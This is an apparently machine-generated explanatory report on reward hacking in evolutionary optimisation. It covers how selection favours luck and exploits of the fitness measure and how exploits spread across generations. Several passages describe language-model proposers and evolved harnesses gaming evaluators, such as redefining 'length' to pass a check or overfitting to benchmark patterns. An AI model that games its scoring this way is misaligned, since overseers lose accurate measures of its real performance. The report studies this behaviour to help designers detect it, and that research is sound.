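# Reward hacking by evolved agents: how exploits of the fitness measure are selected and inherited

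## Evolutionary optimisation and what counts as exploiting the fitness measure

Evolutionary optimisation is a family of computer search methods modelled on biological evolution. A program keeps a collection of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them, scores each copy automatically, and uses the high scorers to make the next round of copies. Engineers use it where they can measure how well a design performs but can't write down how to build a good one. Its best-known hazard is that a candidate can earn a high score without doing what the designer intended, which AI safety researchers call reward hacking. In an evolutionary system, the high score also causes that candidate to be copied, so its descendants can inherit the exploit.

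Researchers in digital evolution often find that they have selected for something other than what they intended. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), who collected first-hand anecdotes from researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, suspect that this is the most common kind of surprise.

### The loop

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, and any medium that supplies all three will do, computer memory included. Take a simulated walker: a two-legged figure in a physics simulator, whose designer wants it to walk. A small neural network turns its sensor readings into motor commands, and a list of numbers, the network's weights, determines how. That list plays the part of the genome. The loop runs like this:

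1. Fill a population with, say, a hundred walkers whose weights are random. Nearly all of them fall over at once.
2. Run each walker in the simulator and record how far it gets.
3. Choose the walkers that got farthest as parents.
4. Copy the parents, nudging the weights of each copy at random.
5. Put the copies in place of the old population and return to step 2.

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) write step 4 as θ′ = θ + σε in *Deep Neuroevolution*. Here θ is the parent's list of weights, ε contains a separate random draw from a bell curve for each weight, and σ sets the size of the changes. The offspring keeps most of what its parent had, so it usually inherits whatever raised the parent's score. Offspring of the same parent in the same round are *siblings*. A *lineage* is a line of descent from an ancestor through successive selected offspring, and the *parent pool* is the set of candidates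 that may currently reproduce.

In *Evolving Stable Strategies*, David Ha (2017) evolved a walker with 24 sensor inputs and four motors to cross randomly generated terrain. Its score came mostly from distance travelled, minus a small penalty for motor effort. Finishing a map generally earned more than 300 points.

### What can evolve

The loop works on almost anything a computer can copy, alter and score. Such and colleagues evolved networks of more than four million weights to play Atari video games from the screen image. In 1994 work that Lehman and colleagues describe, Karl Sims evolved both the bodies of virtual creatures, which were built from connected blocks, and the networks that drove their joints. A walker's genome could also include leg length and torso height.

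*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) studies systems that evolve programs. A language model rewrites a parent program, an evaluator runs the result, and a search procedure selects programs for the next round. Over runs of 100 iterations, the best program at the end was a median of only six steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest tasks. Most of the remaining effort went into branches that died out.

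A more recent target is the *harness* of a language-model agent, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a language model whose weights stay fixed. The harness determines what information reaches the model, which tools it can use and when to treat a task as done. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a solver attempts tasks with the current harness, and a proposer reads the record of those attempts and edits the harness. *DarwinX* (2026) applies selection to a population of harnesses around one frozen model and reports an average gain of about 17 points over four benchmarks, though the value of such a gain depends on how it was achieved.

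### The measure and the aim

The *fitness measure* is the automatic score that determines which candidates reproduce in an evolutionary algorithm. The *intended aim* is what the designer wanted that score to represent. For the walker, the measure might be the distance from the starting line to the foremost point of its body after ten seconds, while the aim is for it to walk on any reasonable terrain.

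Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, links the mismatch between the fitness measure and the objective to Goodhart's law, the economists' maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He defines reward hacking as optimisation that finds unexpected ways to maximise the fitness measure without achieving the objective, as when a cleaning robot that earns a point for every mess it clears makes new messes to clear. He distinguishes this from negative side effects, in which a robot achieves its objective but causes harm in the process, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room.

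In this report, an *exploit* is a heritable feature that raises the measured score without serving the intended aim. Whether a feature counts as an exploit depends as much on the aim as on the feature. If a designer only wanted something to reach a line five metres away, by any means, a feature that made a walker reach the line by falling would not be an exploit.

### Four ways to score five metres

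Suppose a designer generates twenty terrains at the start of a run, and each evaluation puts a walker on one of them at random. A parent walker covers four metres on average, and four of its siblings each score five metres.

A mutation gave one of the agents a genuinely better gait by lengthening its stride without upsetting its balance. It now walks five metres on any ground the designer is likely to care about.

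Its sibling has a longer torso. It walks four metres, as the parent did, and then topples forwards. Distance is measured to the foremost point of the body, so the fall adds a metre. This is an exploit, and a similar one occurred in Sims's early creatures, which were scored on ground speed and evolved to be tall and fall over.

A walker that moves just as its parent did can also score higher because it drew an easy terrain. This is a *lucky score*, meaning a score that is above the candidate's own average because of chance in one evaluation, an advantage its offspring do not inherit. Ha worried that weak walkers would advance this way, so he scored every walker on its average over 16 runs, which took sixteen times as much simulation per candidate. His final walker averaged more than 300 points across 100 consecutive random trials, while the best one without the averaging managed 220 to 230.

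The remaining sibling has overfitted to the tests: its weights suit the bumps and gaps of those twenty terrains and no others. Lehman points out that experimenters in evolutionary robotics often test a controller in the same situations they evolved it in, which leaves such overfitting undetected. Pelleriti and colleagues checked for overfitting by re-scoring evolved contest programs on private tests that the search had not used. On one problem, the system ShinkaEvolve had improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests. Another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 points on the same problem, so the problem alone did not cause ShinkaEvolve's loss.

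All four siblings look identical to a selection step that receives a single number from each. Further measurements separate some of them:

| Sibling | First score | Average over many runs on the twenty terrains | Average score on new terrain | Distance walked on new terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better gait | 5 m | 5 m | 5 m | 5 m |
| Topples forwards | 5 m | 5 m | 5 m | 4 m |
| Easy terrain | 5 m | 4 m | 4 m | 4 m |
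| Fits the twenty terrains | 5 m | 5 m | 4 m | 4 m |

*Re-evaluation*, scoring the same candidate again with fresh randomness, is enough to expose the lucky walker. A *held-out evaluation*, a test that played no part in selection, also exposes the overfitted one. The toppling walker passes both because they measure distance the same way selection did, even on new terrain. To detect it, someone has to watch it move or measure something else.

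In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, a study of evolving language-model agents, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) write a single observed score as Ŷ(A) = Y(A) + ε, where A is the candidate, Y(A) is its expected score over repeated evaluations, and ε is noise that averages out to zero. They call Y(A) the candidate's true quality. By that definition, the toppling walker has a true quality of five metres. Y(A) excludes luck but does not separate merit from exploits or overfitting, so Zeng and colleagues have to treat evaluation shortcuts separately.

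The line between an exploit and overfitting is less clear than the walker example suggests. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) count both as "overfitting", which they define as any mechanism that relies on a pattern peculiar to the benchmark or the search tasks. Examples range from constant answers and hard-coded lookup tables to thresholds tuned to the benchmark's statistics. They examined 21 cases in which evolving a harness had produced a statistically significant gain, and on average they traced 54% of the gain to overfitting. Another 14% came from extra computation, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote, which is a real improvement but one the designer could have made without evolution. The rest is an upper bound on general improvement, since they could subtract only the shortcuts they detected. The share due to overfitting also varied widely.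 It was 98% when the Meta-Harness framework evolved harnesses for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but usually zero on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench.

A practical way to tell overfitting from an exploit is to ask what the designer would have to change. The problem is overfitting if more terrains would fix it, and an exploit if the walker would keep scoring well on a million terrains and only a different measure would stop it. Some lookup tables will still be hard to classify.

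A related term, *fragile solution*, refers to a candidate whose high score disappears under small changes in starting conditions, environment or test, whatever the cause. The overfitted walker is fragile. A simulated four-legged robot that Ha evolved to walk straight ahead was also somewhat fragile, because it could not always keep a toy duck on its back when he added one. Exploits need not be fragile, though. When Ha replaced the duck with a ball, the search produced a robot that let the ball slide into a hole meant for its legs and carried it across the floor there, which seems a very steady way to hold it.

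### Why no intention is needed

The walker exploits the fitness measure without intending to, although the word "hacking" suggests intent. Nothing in its network represents the score, and the variation step, θ′ = θ + σε, contains no term for distance, walking or the designer's wishes. Mutations are random and most do harm, but a few lengthen the stride and a few lengthen the torso. Selection then sorts the results by a single score, which counts a metre of falling the same as a metre of walking. After enough generations, the population fills with walkers that look as though somebody had designed them to exploit the scoring rule.

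Exploits are also easier to find in many tasks because, as Lehman and colleagues observe, a loophole is often functionally simpler than the real task. Toppling takes one change to the torso, while a better gait may require many weights to change together, so blind variation is likely to produce the fall sooner. Their collection can't show how much sooner or how often this happens, because the editors chose the most striking of 90 submissions.

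### When a language model proposes the variations

Mutation can no longer safely be assumed to be blind when a language model writes the offspring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system. The user supplies a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function that the system cannot edit. Reward hacking was still a frequent failure, and Bäuerle and colleagues call the hacks potentially "particularly ingenious" because a language model does the mutating. One user described a program that defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Random changes to a list of numbers would not plausibly produce such a hack. Users also had trouble recognising luck, and one could not tell whether a good result was a new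 strategy or "just a lucky configuration".

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to predict what a flawed evaluator will accept from the act of exploiting it. In the coding environment it examined, visible hacking appeared only once a model had a measurable degree of that ability, and safety behaviour could partly suppress the hacking while the ability remained. A proposer in an evolutionary loop may therefore know that an edit is a cheat. In harness evolution, it typically reads past scores and records of attempts, from which it can learn what the evaluator accepts. That knowledge presumably affects how often exploits arise and how elaborate they are, but when selection depends only on the score, a deliberate cheat and an accidental one with equal scores are equally likely to be selected.

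### How the loop picks parents

"Choose the walkers that got farthest" can be implemented in several ways. *The Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (2025) by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, describes the standard schemes. Truncation selection ranks the population and lets only the top fraction reproduce. Tournament selection draws a small group at random and picks the best, so a middling walker can become a parent if the others in its group did worse.

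*Elitism* means keeping the best-scoring candidates unchanged into the next generation, so that a good walker is not lost to a bad mutation. Such and colleagues combined it with truncation and kept one elite per generation. Because their scores were noisy, they chose the elite by running each of the top ten candidates through 30 additional episodes and keeping the one with the highest mean.

Other methods keep an archive of the best candidate of each behavioural type. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the standard example, MAP-Elites. The user picks a few features, such as a robot's height, weight and energy use, and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. Each cell holds the best performer found so far with those features. The algorithm picks a cell at random, mutates its occupant, works out which cell the offspring belongs in,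 and puts it there if the cell is empty or the offspring scores higher than the current occupant. In a grid sorted by height, tall robots compete only with other tall robots, so the walker that topples could take over the cell for tall bodies, but short robots that had learned to walk would keep theirs.

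## Theory of selection among siblings: why luck and exploits win

Truncation, tournaments and MAP-Elites compare different sets of candidates, but all of them select for higher scores. Suppose several siblings get one score each and the highest wins. The winner probably has more merit, more luck or a better exploit than the others, and with a few assumptions we can calculate how much of its advantage is merit.

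### Three parts of a score

The formula from Zeng and colleagues, Ŷ = Y + ε, separates a candidate's long-run average score from the luck of one evaluation. Splitting Y into what the designer wanted and what an exploit adds gives

Ŷ = M + X + ε

M is merit, the part of the score that comes from serving the intended aim. X is the exploit gain, and ε is the noise, which is positive for a lucky score and negative for an unlucky one.

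The walker with the better gait has M = 5, X = 0 and ε = 0. The one that topples has M = 4 and X = 1, and the one that drew an easy terrain has M = 4 and ε = 1. The overfitted walker's extra metre also counts towards X here, because it would recur at every re-evaluation on the same twenty terrains.

### How far ahead the winner is

In a hypothetical example, ten siblings have no exploits, and each is evaluated once. Their merits follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in each score is independent of merit and also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2.

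The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score should be about 1.54 × √5 ≈ 3.44 points above the group's average.

The winner's lead d is the sum of its merit m and its luck d − m. If both follow bell curves, with standard deviations s for merit and e for luck, a split becomes less probable as m²/s² + (d − m)²/e² grows. That sum is smallest when merit and luck are in the ratio s² to e², and for bell curves the most probable split is also the average one. Here the ratio is 1 to 4, so on average the winner's lead consists of 0.69 points of merit, the only part its offspring can inherit, and 2.75 points of luck.

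In general, with κ(n) for the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

- expected measured lead = κ(n) × √(s² + e²)
- merit's share of the lead = s² / (s² + e²)

The second formula does not contain n. Adding siblings raises the winner's merit, but in this example it adds four times as much luck.

| Siblings | Measured lead | Merit | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
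| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

Adding siblings is also an inefficient way to raise the winner's merit, since a hundred times as many evaluations only about doubles the lead. With forty evaluations, scoring forty siblings once each would give a winner with 0.97 points of merit on average. Scoring ten siblings four times each and averaging their scores would halve the noise and give a winner with 1.09 points.

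The calculation has a long history in evolutionary computation. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, used the same statistics of the highest draw to predict how strongly a tournament of a given size selects, with and without noise, and found the predictions accurate on a simple test problem. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derived a version for language models that rewrite their own instructions. They noted that it is essentially the breeder's equation of quantitative genetics, R = h²S, where the response to selection (R) is the parents' measured advantage (S) multiplied by the heritable share of the variation (h²). Across nine experimental settings, the formula's predicted ratio of true to measured lead was off by 0.064 on average. It overstated merit's share in settings where a few rewrites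 had extreme effects, because the bell curve it assumes does not allow for them. Replacing the assumed curve for merit with the observed distribution cut the average error to 0.034.

The table shows the winner's lead over its siblings, not over its parent. Most mutations do harm. If the average sibling is one point worse than its parent, the winner of ten scores on average 2.44 points above the parent's true merit but is really 0.31 points worse. Hu and Tang consider a single offspring that is worse than its parent by one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. It scores higher than its parent about 16% of the time, and in those cases luck has contributed an average of 1.53 standard deviations.

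### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name Smith and Winkler introduced in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased, because an option is more likely to come top when its error is positive. In the example with ten siblings, the expected disappointment is the 2.75 points of luck.

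Smith and Winkler's example has three options whose estimates each have a standard deviation of one. If all three have the same true value, the expected disappointment is 0.85. An error in the original paper's simulation made the disappointment appear to shrink faster than it does as the true values move apart, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures. With true values one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three units apart, it is 0.07, and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

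The curse is therefore worst when the options are nearly equal, as siblings that differ from one parent by a small mutation usually are. If they are exactly equal, the winner's lead is entirely luck. A business that picks a disappointing project will eventually see the result in its accounts, but in an evolutionary run the disappointment shows up only if someone scores the winner again.

A Bayesian correction multiplies each sibling's measured lead by merit's share, so that 3.44 becomes 0.69. This corrects the estimate of the winner's merit but doesn't change which sibling wins, because multiplying every lead by the same number keeps them in the same order. If noise is the only problem and affects all siblings equally, the top scorer is still the best choice.

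### Luck, exploits and the forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can separate it from the goal:

- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches unusual cases, where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
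- **Causal:** someone intervenes to raise the measure, and the intervention breaks its connection with the goal.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with other goals exploits the fact that someone else is relying on the measure.

Luck is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as a goal plus normally distributed noise, which is the formula above without X, and argue that no inexact measure can avoid it. It is debatable whether this should be called Goodhart's law. The online commentary *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the statistical relationship between measure and goal still holds under this kind of selection. The table supports the objection, since merit makes up 20% of the lead whether there are two siblings or a thousand. But selection does make it a mistake to read the winner's score as its merit.

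An exploit is usually a case of extremal Goodhart, though the classification depends on how exploit gains vary. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an "ignored additional cause", where something other than the goal also affects the measure. In the walker example, both walking and falling over add distance. If every sibling stumbled forwards at the finish by a slightly different amount, the falls would act like extra noise, and the effect would be regressional. The toppling walker is extremal because distance was a good guide to walking for the bodies the designer had in mind, but stopped being one when mutation produced a torso long enough for a fall to add a metre. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat, using Bayesian inference, and the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. A designer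 can estimate noise by scoring one walker several times, but repeated tests of short walkers would not reveal what happens with tall ones.

Blind mutation is neither causal nor adversarial in this scheme, because it does not intervene on the measure and involves no agent that knows about the measure, but a language model that writes the offspring may be both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examined how optimisation degrades a learned reward, but left adversarial Goodhart aside on the grounds that its models were too weak for such strategies. That assumption is no longer safe for models that can redefine what "length" means inside a program.

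The exploit term can be calculated in the same way as luck when its size varies normally from sibling to sibling. Suppose exploit gains have a standard deviation of 2 and there is no noise. The winner of ten again leads by 3.44 points, with 0.69 from merit, but the other 2.75 now comes from exploits. Averaging repeated scores can remove the luck in the first example, but it doesn't reduce the exploit gains here.

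### Why noise favours large exploits

Now compare two siblings, one of which has a true average score d points higher than the other. Each gets one evaluation, with noise of standard deviation e. The difference between their scores then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of e√2, so the better one comes out ahead with probability

P = Φ(d / (e√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The formula makes no distinction between a difference that comes from merit and one that comes from an exploit.

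Zeng and colleagues measured noise of roughly 4 points on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. With noise of 4 points, a genuine improvement of one point wins 57% of the time, while an exploit worth 15 points wins 99.6% of the time.

| True advantage | Chance of outscoring one rival |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 57% |
| 2 points | 64% |
| 5 points | 81% |
| 10 points | 96% |
| 15 points | 99.6% |

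The contrast is starker among ten siblings. If one is better by a point and the other nine are equal, it takes first place about 14% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. If it has the 15-point exploit instead, it wins 97% of the time. Over many rounds, selection would lose most of the small real gains and keep almost every large exploit. To rank the one-point improvement as reliably as the exploit, a designer would have to average 225 evaluations of each candidate, because the number required grows with the square of the ratio between the two advantages.

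This argument depends on exploits raising the score more than real improvements in merit do. A sibling with a 15-point improvement in merit would also win 99.6% of the time, and such improvements may be common early in a run, when nearly every walker falls over. They presumably become rarer as the easy ones run out, while the noise does not necessarily shrink. Exploits can stay large because one trick may raise the score on most tests at once.

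Evolution can still improve solutions when the fitness scores are noisy. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024) analyses an algorithm that keeps one parent and replaces it with its best offspring if that offspring scores at least as well as the parent. The task, OneMax, is to turn a random string of n bits into all ones, and the score is the number of ones. Noise can corrupt some bits before the count in a constant fraction of evaluations. The paper proves that if the number of offspring is at least a certain multiple of the logarithm of n, the noise does not change how the running time grows with n. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (Ivanova, Antipov and Doerr, 2023) reports simulations of a related algorithm on strings of 1,024 bits, in which populations of 5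 to 10 gave the best results under heavy noise.

These results fit the first table, where the winner's merit keeps rising with the number of siblings even though luck rises faster. But OneMax has no exploits, because its fitness measure, the number of ones, is exactly what the designer wants.

Noise can even help when the measure is misleading. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (Qian, Yu and Zhou, 2013) proves that noise lengthens the expected search on OneMax but shortens it on a problem where the best string is all ones and every other string scores higher the more zeros it has. Noise also weakens selection for exploits. If exploit gains and noise both have a standard deviation of 2, the winner of ten carries an average of 2.05 points of exploit, compared with 2.75 without noise. But its merit also falls, from 0.69 to 0.51, so adding noise on purpose would be a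 poor defence.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculations so far assume that siblings have equally noisy scores, that their errors are independent, that merit and exploits are unrelated, and that all these quantities follow a bell curve.

When some siblings' scores are noisier than others', picking the top scorer favours the noisier ones. If ten siblings have identical merit and one has scores that are twice as noisy as the rest, it comes first about 24% of the time instead of 10%. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* (Goschin, Littman and Ackley, 2011) demonstrated this with a dice game. A player keeps rolling and adds up the points but loses everything on a four, and each candidate is a rule to stop at 10, 16 or 22 points. When only the top 10% of scorers reproduced, the population converged on the riskiest rule. When the top 50% did, it converged on the most cautious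 one. Strict selection favours candidates with the highest best scores, and the 22-point rule's best scores are the highest. When noise is unequal, a Bayesian correction would change the ranking because it would discount the noisier scores more heavily.

Errors that siblings share distort selection among them less. If all ten walkers face the same easy terrain, their scores rise together and their order stays the same. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 44% to 60% of the noise variance in comparisons with the parent was specific to each candidate. If half of the noise variance in the ten-sibling example were shared, the share of the lead due to merit would rise from a fifth to a third. Shared errors still distort the comparison with the parent, so a whole group of siblings can look like an improvement when none of them is.

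A trade-off between merit and exploits is more serious. A longer torso, for example, might make a walker clumsier. If merit's standard deviation stays at 1 and the exploit's at 2, a correlation of −0.5 between them means that selection gains no merit on average, because the merit expected from a high score is offset by the merit lost to the larger exploit that tends to come with it. At a correlation of −0.75 and with no noise, the winner of ten siblings scores on average 2.18 points more than the average sibling but has 0.54 points less merit.

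### The rare but enormous exploit

The assumption of bell curves matters most. Under a bell curve, very large values are so improbable that a big lead nearly always comes partly from merit and partly from everything else that affects the score. The gains from many exploits don't follow a bell curve, because most siblings don't have the exploit and the few that do gain a great deal.

In the earlier example, merit has a standard deviation of 1 and noise has a standard deviation of 2. If one sibling in a hundred, at random, also carries an exploit worth 50 points, any sibling with the exploit will beat every sibling without it.

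| Siblings | Chance that at least one has the exploit | Winner's merit if no exploit existed | Winner's merit with the exploit possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1.45 | 0.67 |

Going from ten siblings to a hundred now makes the expected winner worse. With a thousand, the winner almost certainly has the exploit, and merit only decides which of the ten or so siblings with the exploit wins. The designer runs a thousand evaluations and gets about as much merit as ten would have supplied.

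If exploits also vary enormously in size, even that contest stops selecting for merit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model a score as the sum of true value and an independent error, and study the average true value of candidates whose scores exceed a threshold. The result depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become less probable. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of true value, the average falls back to that of a randomly picked candidate as the threshold rises, because a huge score most likely comes from a single huge error. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and true value has no upper limit, the average keeps rising with the threshold.

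*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure. It is useless under what the paper calls the weak Goodhart's law and harmful under the strong one.

It is hard to know in advance which kind of tail an evolutionary system has, because that depends on exploits nobody has seen yet. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two learned reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, but this is little evidence about a physics simulator with a bug in it. They also note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. Benchmarks scored from 0 to 100 are bounded, but the bound only helps much if it is close to what honest candidates can achieve. If honest candidates reach 50, an exploit can still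 add another 50 points, which is more than twelve times the standard deviation of the noise in the Terminal-Bench example.

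## Theory of inheritance: how a false score lasts across generations

The winner of a round becomes a parent, and its offspring are tested in turn. They inherit its merit and its exploits but not its luck, so luck stops mattering after one round unless the algorithm keeps a lucky parent's old score, as some do. An exploit can last longer, either because it spreads through the population or, if it works only some of the time, because each new set of siblings gives it another chance to work.

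### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders face the same problem. A cow that gives an exceptional amount of milk may have good genes or a good pasture, and her calves inherit only the genes. In the breeder's equation from the previous section, R = h²S, S is the selected parents' lead over their generation's average, h² is the heritable share of that lead, and R is the part their offspring keep.

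*Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on quantitative genetics, shows that the offspring of exceptional parents are usually less exceptional, because a measured trait is an imperfect guide to what a parent transmits.

Clones pass on all of their genetic value, not just part of it as sexually reproducing parents do, so for clones the chapter replaces h² with H², the share of variance due to all genetic effects. An evolutionary algorithm that only copies and mutates is close to the clonal case. If the score is the sum of independent merit, exploit gain and noise terms, H² is the variance of merit plus the variance of exploit gains, divided by the total variance.

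In another example with ten siblings, the standard deviations are 1 for merit, 2 for exploit gains and 2 for noise. The variances are 1, 4 and 4, so H² is 5/9. On average, the winner scores about 4.6 points above the mean, of which 0.51 come from merit, 2.05 from exploits and 2.05 from noise. Before any new mutations, its offspring keep 2.56 points of that lead, because they inherit the merit and the exploits but not the noise. Exploits account for four fifths of the inherited lead.

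The difference grows with time. If every round supplied as much new variation as this one, ten rounds would add about 5 points of merit and 20 points of exploit to the lineage. The latest winner's score would still contain only about 2 points of luck, because each generation's luck replaces the previous generation's.

*Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* describes earlier work that used the breeder's equation to analyse genetic algorithms. The equation assumes that the measured trait itself causes the differences in reproduction. This is true by design when an algorithm selects on a score, but it is much less safe to assume in nature than in artificial breeding, according to *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, a study of selection in wild birds.

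The equation also assumes that the offspring's expected score rises linearly with the parent's, which is false when an exploit is rare and enormous. In the earlier example, one sibling in a hundred had an exploit worth 50 points, merit had a standard deviation of 1, and noise had a standard deviation of 2. A parent that leads the ordinary siblings by 3 points almost certainly lacks the exploit, and its offspring should keep about a fifth of that lead. A parent that leads by 50 points almost certainly has the exploit, and its offspring should keep nearly all 50. A single heritability figure would therefore be badly wrong for at least one of these parents.

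### How a reliable exploit spreads

Suppose that one walker in a population of a hundred carries an exploit large enough to beat any walker without it. Two-way tournaments fill every place in the next generation, and a winner lacks the exploit only if both contestants lack it. If a share x of the population carries the exploit, both lack it with probability (1 − x)², so the next generation's expected share is

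x′ = 1 − (1 − x)²

The exploit's share grows from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 28%, 47%, 72%, 92% and 99.4% over nine generations. It almost doubles each generation while the exploit is rare. With tournaments of ten, it would pass 99% in three generations.

*On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) defines takeover time as the time the best solution needs to fill a population when selection is the only process at work. A large population offers little protection against an exploit. Under two-way tournaments, an exploit that starts with one carrier in a million needs only 23 generations to spread to more than 99% of the population. *Genetic Algorithms and the Search for Viable String Vacua* (2014) gives the general rule that takeover time grows with the logarithm of the population size p under tournaments, and typically with p log p under roulette-wheel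 selection, which favours parents in proportion to their scores.

A tournament compares only ranks, and *Feedback Control of Turbulent Shear Flows by Genetic Programming* (2015) points out that an individual far ahead of the rest has no better chance of selection than one barely ahead. Without noise, an exploit worth one point would therefore spread as fast as one worth fifty. When scores are noisy, larger exploits spread faster. With the 4 points of noise from the Terminal-Bench example, a one-point improvement would take roughly 65 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population, even if chance did not eliminate it first, while an exploit worth 15 points would take about nine.

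These are average shares, but a single carrier can disappear by chance. In a population of a hundred, a given walker has about a 13% chance of never being drawn for a tournament. Elitism removes that risk for the top scorer.

The arithmetic also assumes faithful copying. If mutation destroys the exploit in a fraction u of offspring, its share x becomes (1 − u)(1 − (1 − x)²) in the next generation and settles at 2 − 1/(1 − u). The exploit remains in 89% of the population if mutation destroys it in one offspring in ten, and in 57% if mutation destroys it in three in ten. It dies out only if mutation destroys it in at least half the offspring, because a carrier under two-way tournaments has at most two copies on average. With larger tournaments, the exploit can survive higher rates of loss. *On Proportions of Fit Individuals in Population of Evolutionary Algorithm* (2015) found a similar pattern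 for correct solutions in experiments with mutation, where the share of optimal ones rose with tournament size.

Without recombination, an exploit spreads with the rest of its carrier's genome, including changes that do nothing or do harm, which biologists call hitchhiking. If the walker that carries a 15-point exploit also has a stiff knee that lowers its score by 3 points, it still leads an ordinary rival by 12 and wins 98% of the time with 4 points of noise. Nine or ten generations later, nearly the whole population has the stiff knee. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, selection among clones removes genetic variation very quickly and leaves only mutation to restore it. The healthy knees in the original population are therefore no longer there to select. Recombination could put the exploit into a body with a good knee, which would recover some merit but leave the exploit in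 place.

After takeover, the exploit no longer affects the choice among carriers, and selection can act on merit again. But losing the exploit lowers an agent's score by 15 points, so a mutant that walks 10 points better but lacks the exploit will usually lose to its siblings, even though it is the candidate the designer wanted.

### Stored scores

A lucky score can't spread this way because offspring don't inherit it, but it can protect the parent that received it. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* notes that an algorithm, unlike nature, can keep its fittest individuals indefinitely. *Evolutionary Dynamics in a Simple Model of Self-Assembly* (2011) compares this practice, called elitism, to having some extremely long-lived members in a population, which keep reproducing and die only when a fitter solution appears. If the algorithm also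 keeps the score from a parent's first evaluation, a lucky parent survives until another solution exceeds that score.

Suppose a parent's stored score is three standard deviations of noise above its true average. A challenger of equal merit has to be at least as lucky, which happens about once in 741 evaluations, so the parent outlasts 740 such challengers on average. Better challengers have an easier time, but not an easy one:

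| Stored score above the parent's true average | Equally good challengers it outlasts, on average | Challengers one standard deviation better that it outlasts, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 43 | 5 |
| 3 | 740 | 43 |
| 4 | 31,600 | 740 |

A score three standard deviations too high is rare in any one evaluation, but a long run has many evaluations, and the stored score is the best of them. If all candidates are equally good, the chance that the next one beats the best of the previous n is 1 in n + 1. A run of a thousand candidates with no real progress would still set six or seven new records after the first score, mostly early on. On a chart of the best score so far, this looks like a search that improved quickly and then slowed as improvements became harder to find.

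The stored score also affects which challengers replace the parent. With noise of 4 points and a stored score 12 points too high, the parent would outlast about 335 challengers with a genuine one-point improvement. A challenger with a 15-point exploit would replace it 77% of the time on the first attempt. A lucky stored score therefore favours large exploits over small real improvements, although a real 15-point improvement would succeed just as often.

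A MAP-Elites archive has the same weakness if it never rescores the candidates in its cells, since each cell can end up holding one that scored well by luck. Keeping several parents instead of one may help, because a single false score then blocks only one place among them. *Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) reports simulations in which severe noise cut the long-run rate of progress by several orders of magnitude when the parent pool was small. This loss shrank rapidly as the pool grew, and the best pool size was larger when the noise was stronger.

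### Repeated trials by siblings

Some exploits are heritable but unreliable. Suppose a walker can catch its foot in the simulator's floor in a way that throws it forward 15 metres, but this only happens in 30% of evaluations. Its average gain is 4.5 metres, and the exploit would usually seem to vanish when the walker was re-evaluated. An evolved player of the video game Q*bert exploited a scoring bug that was about as reliable.

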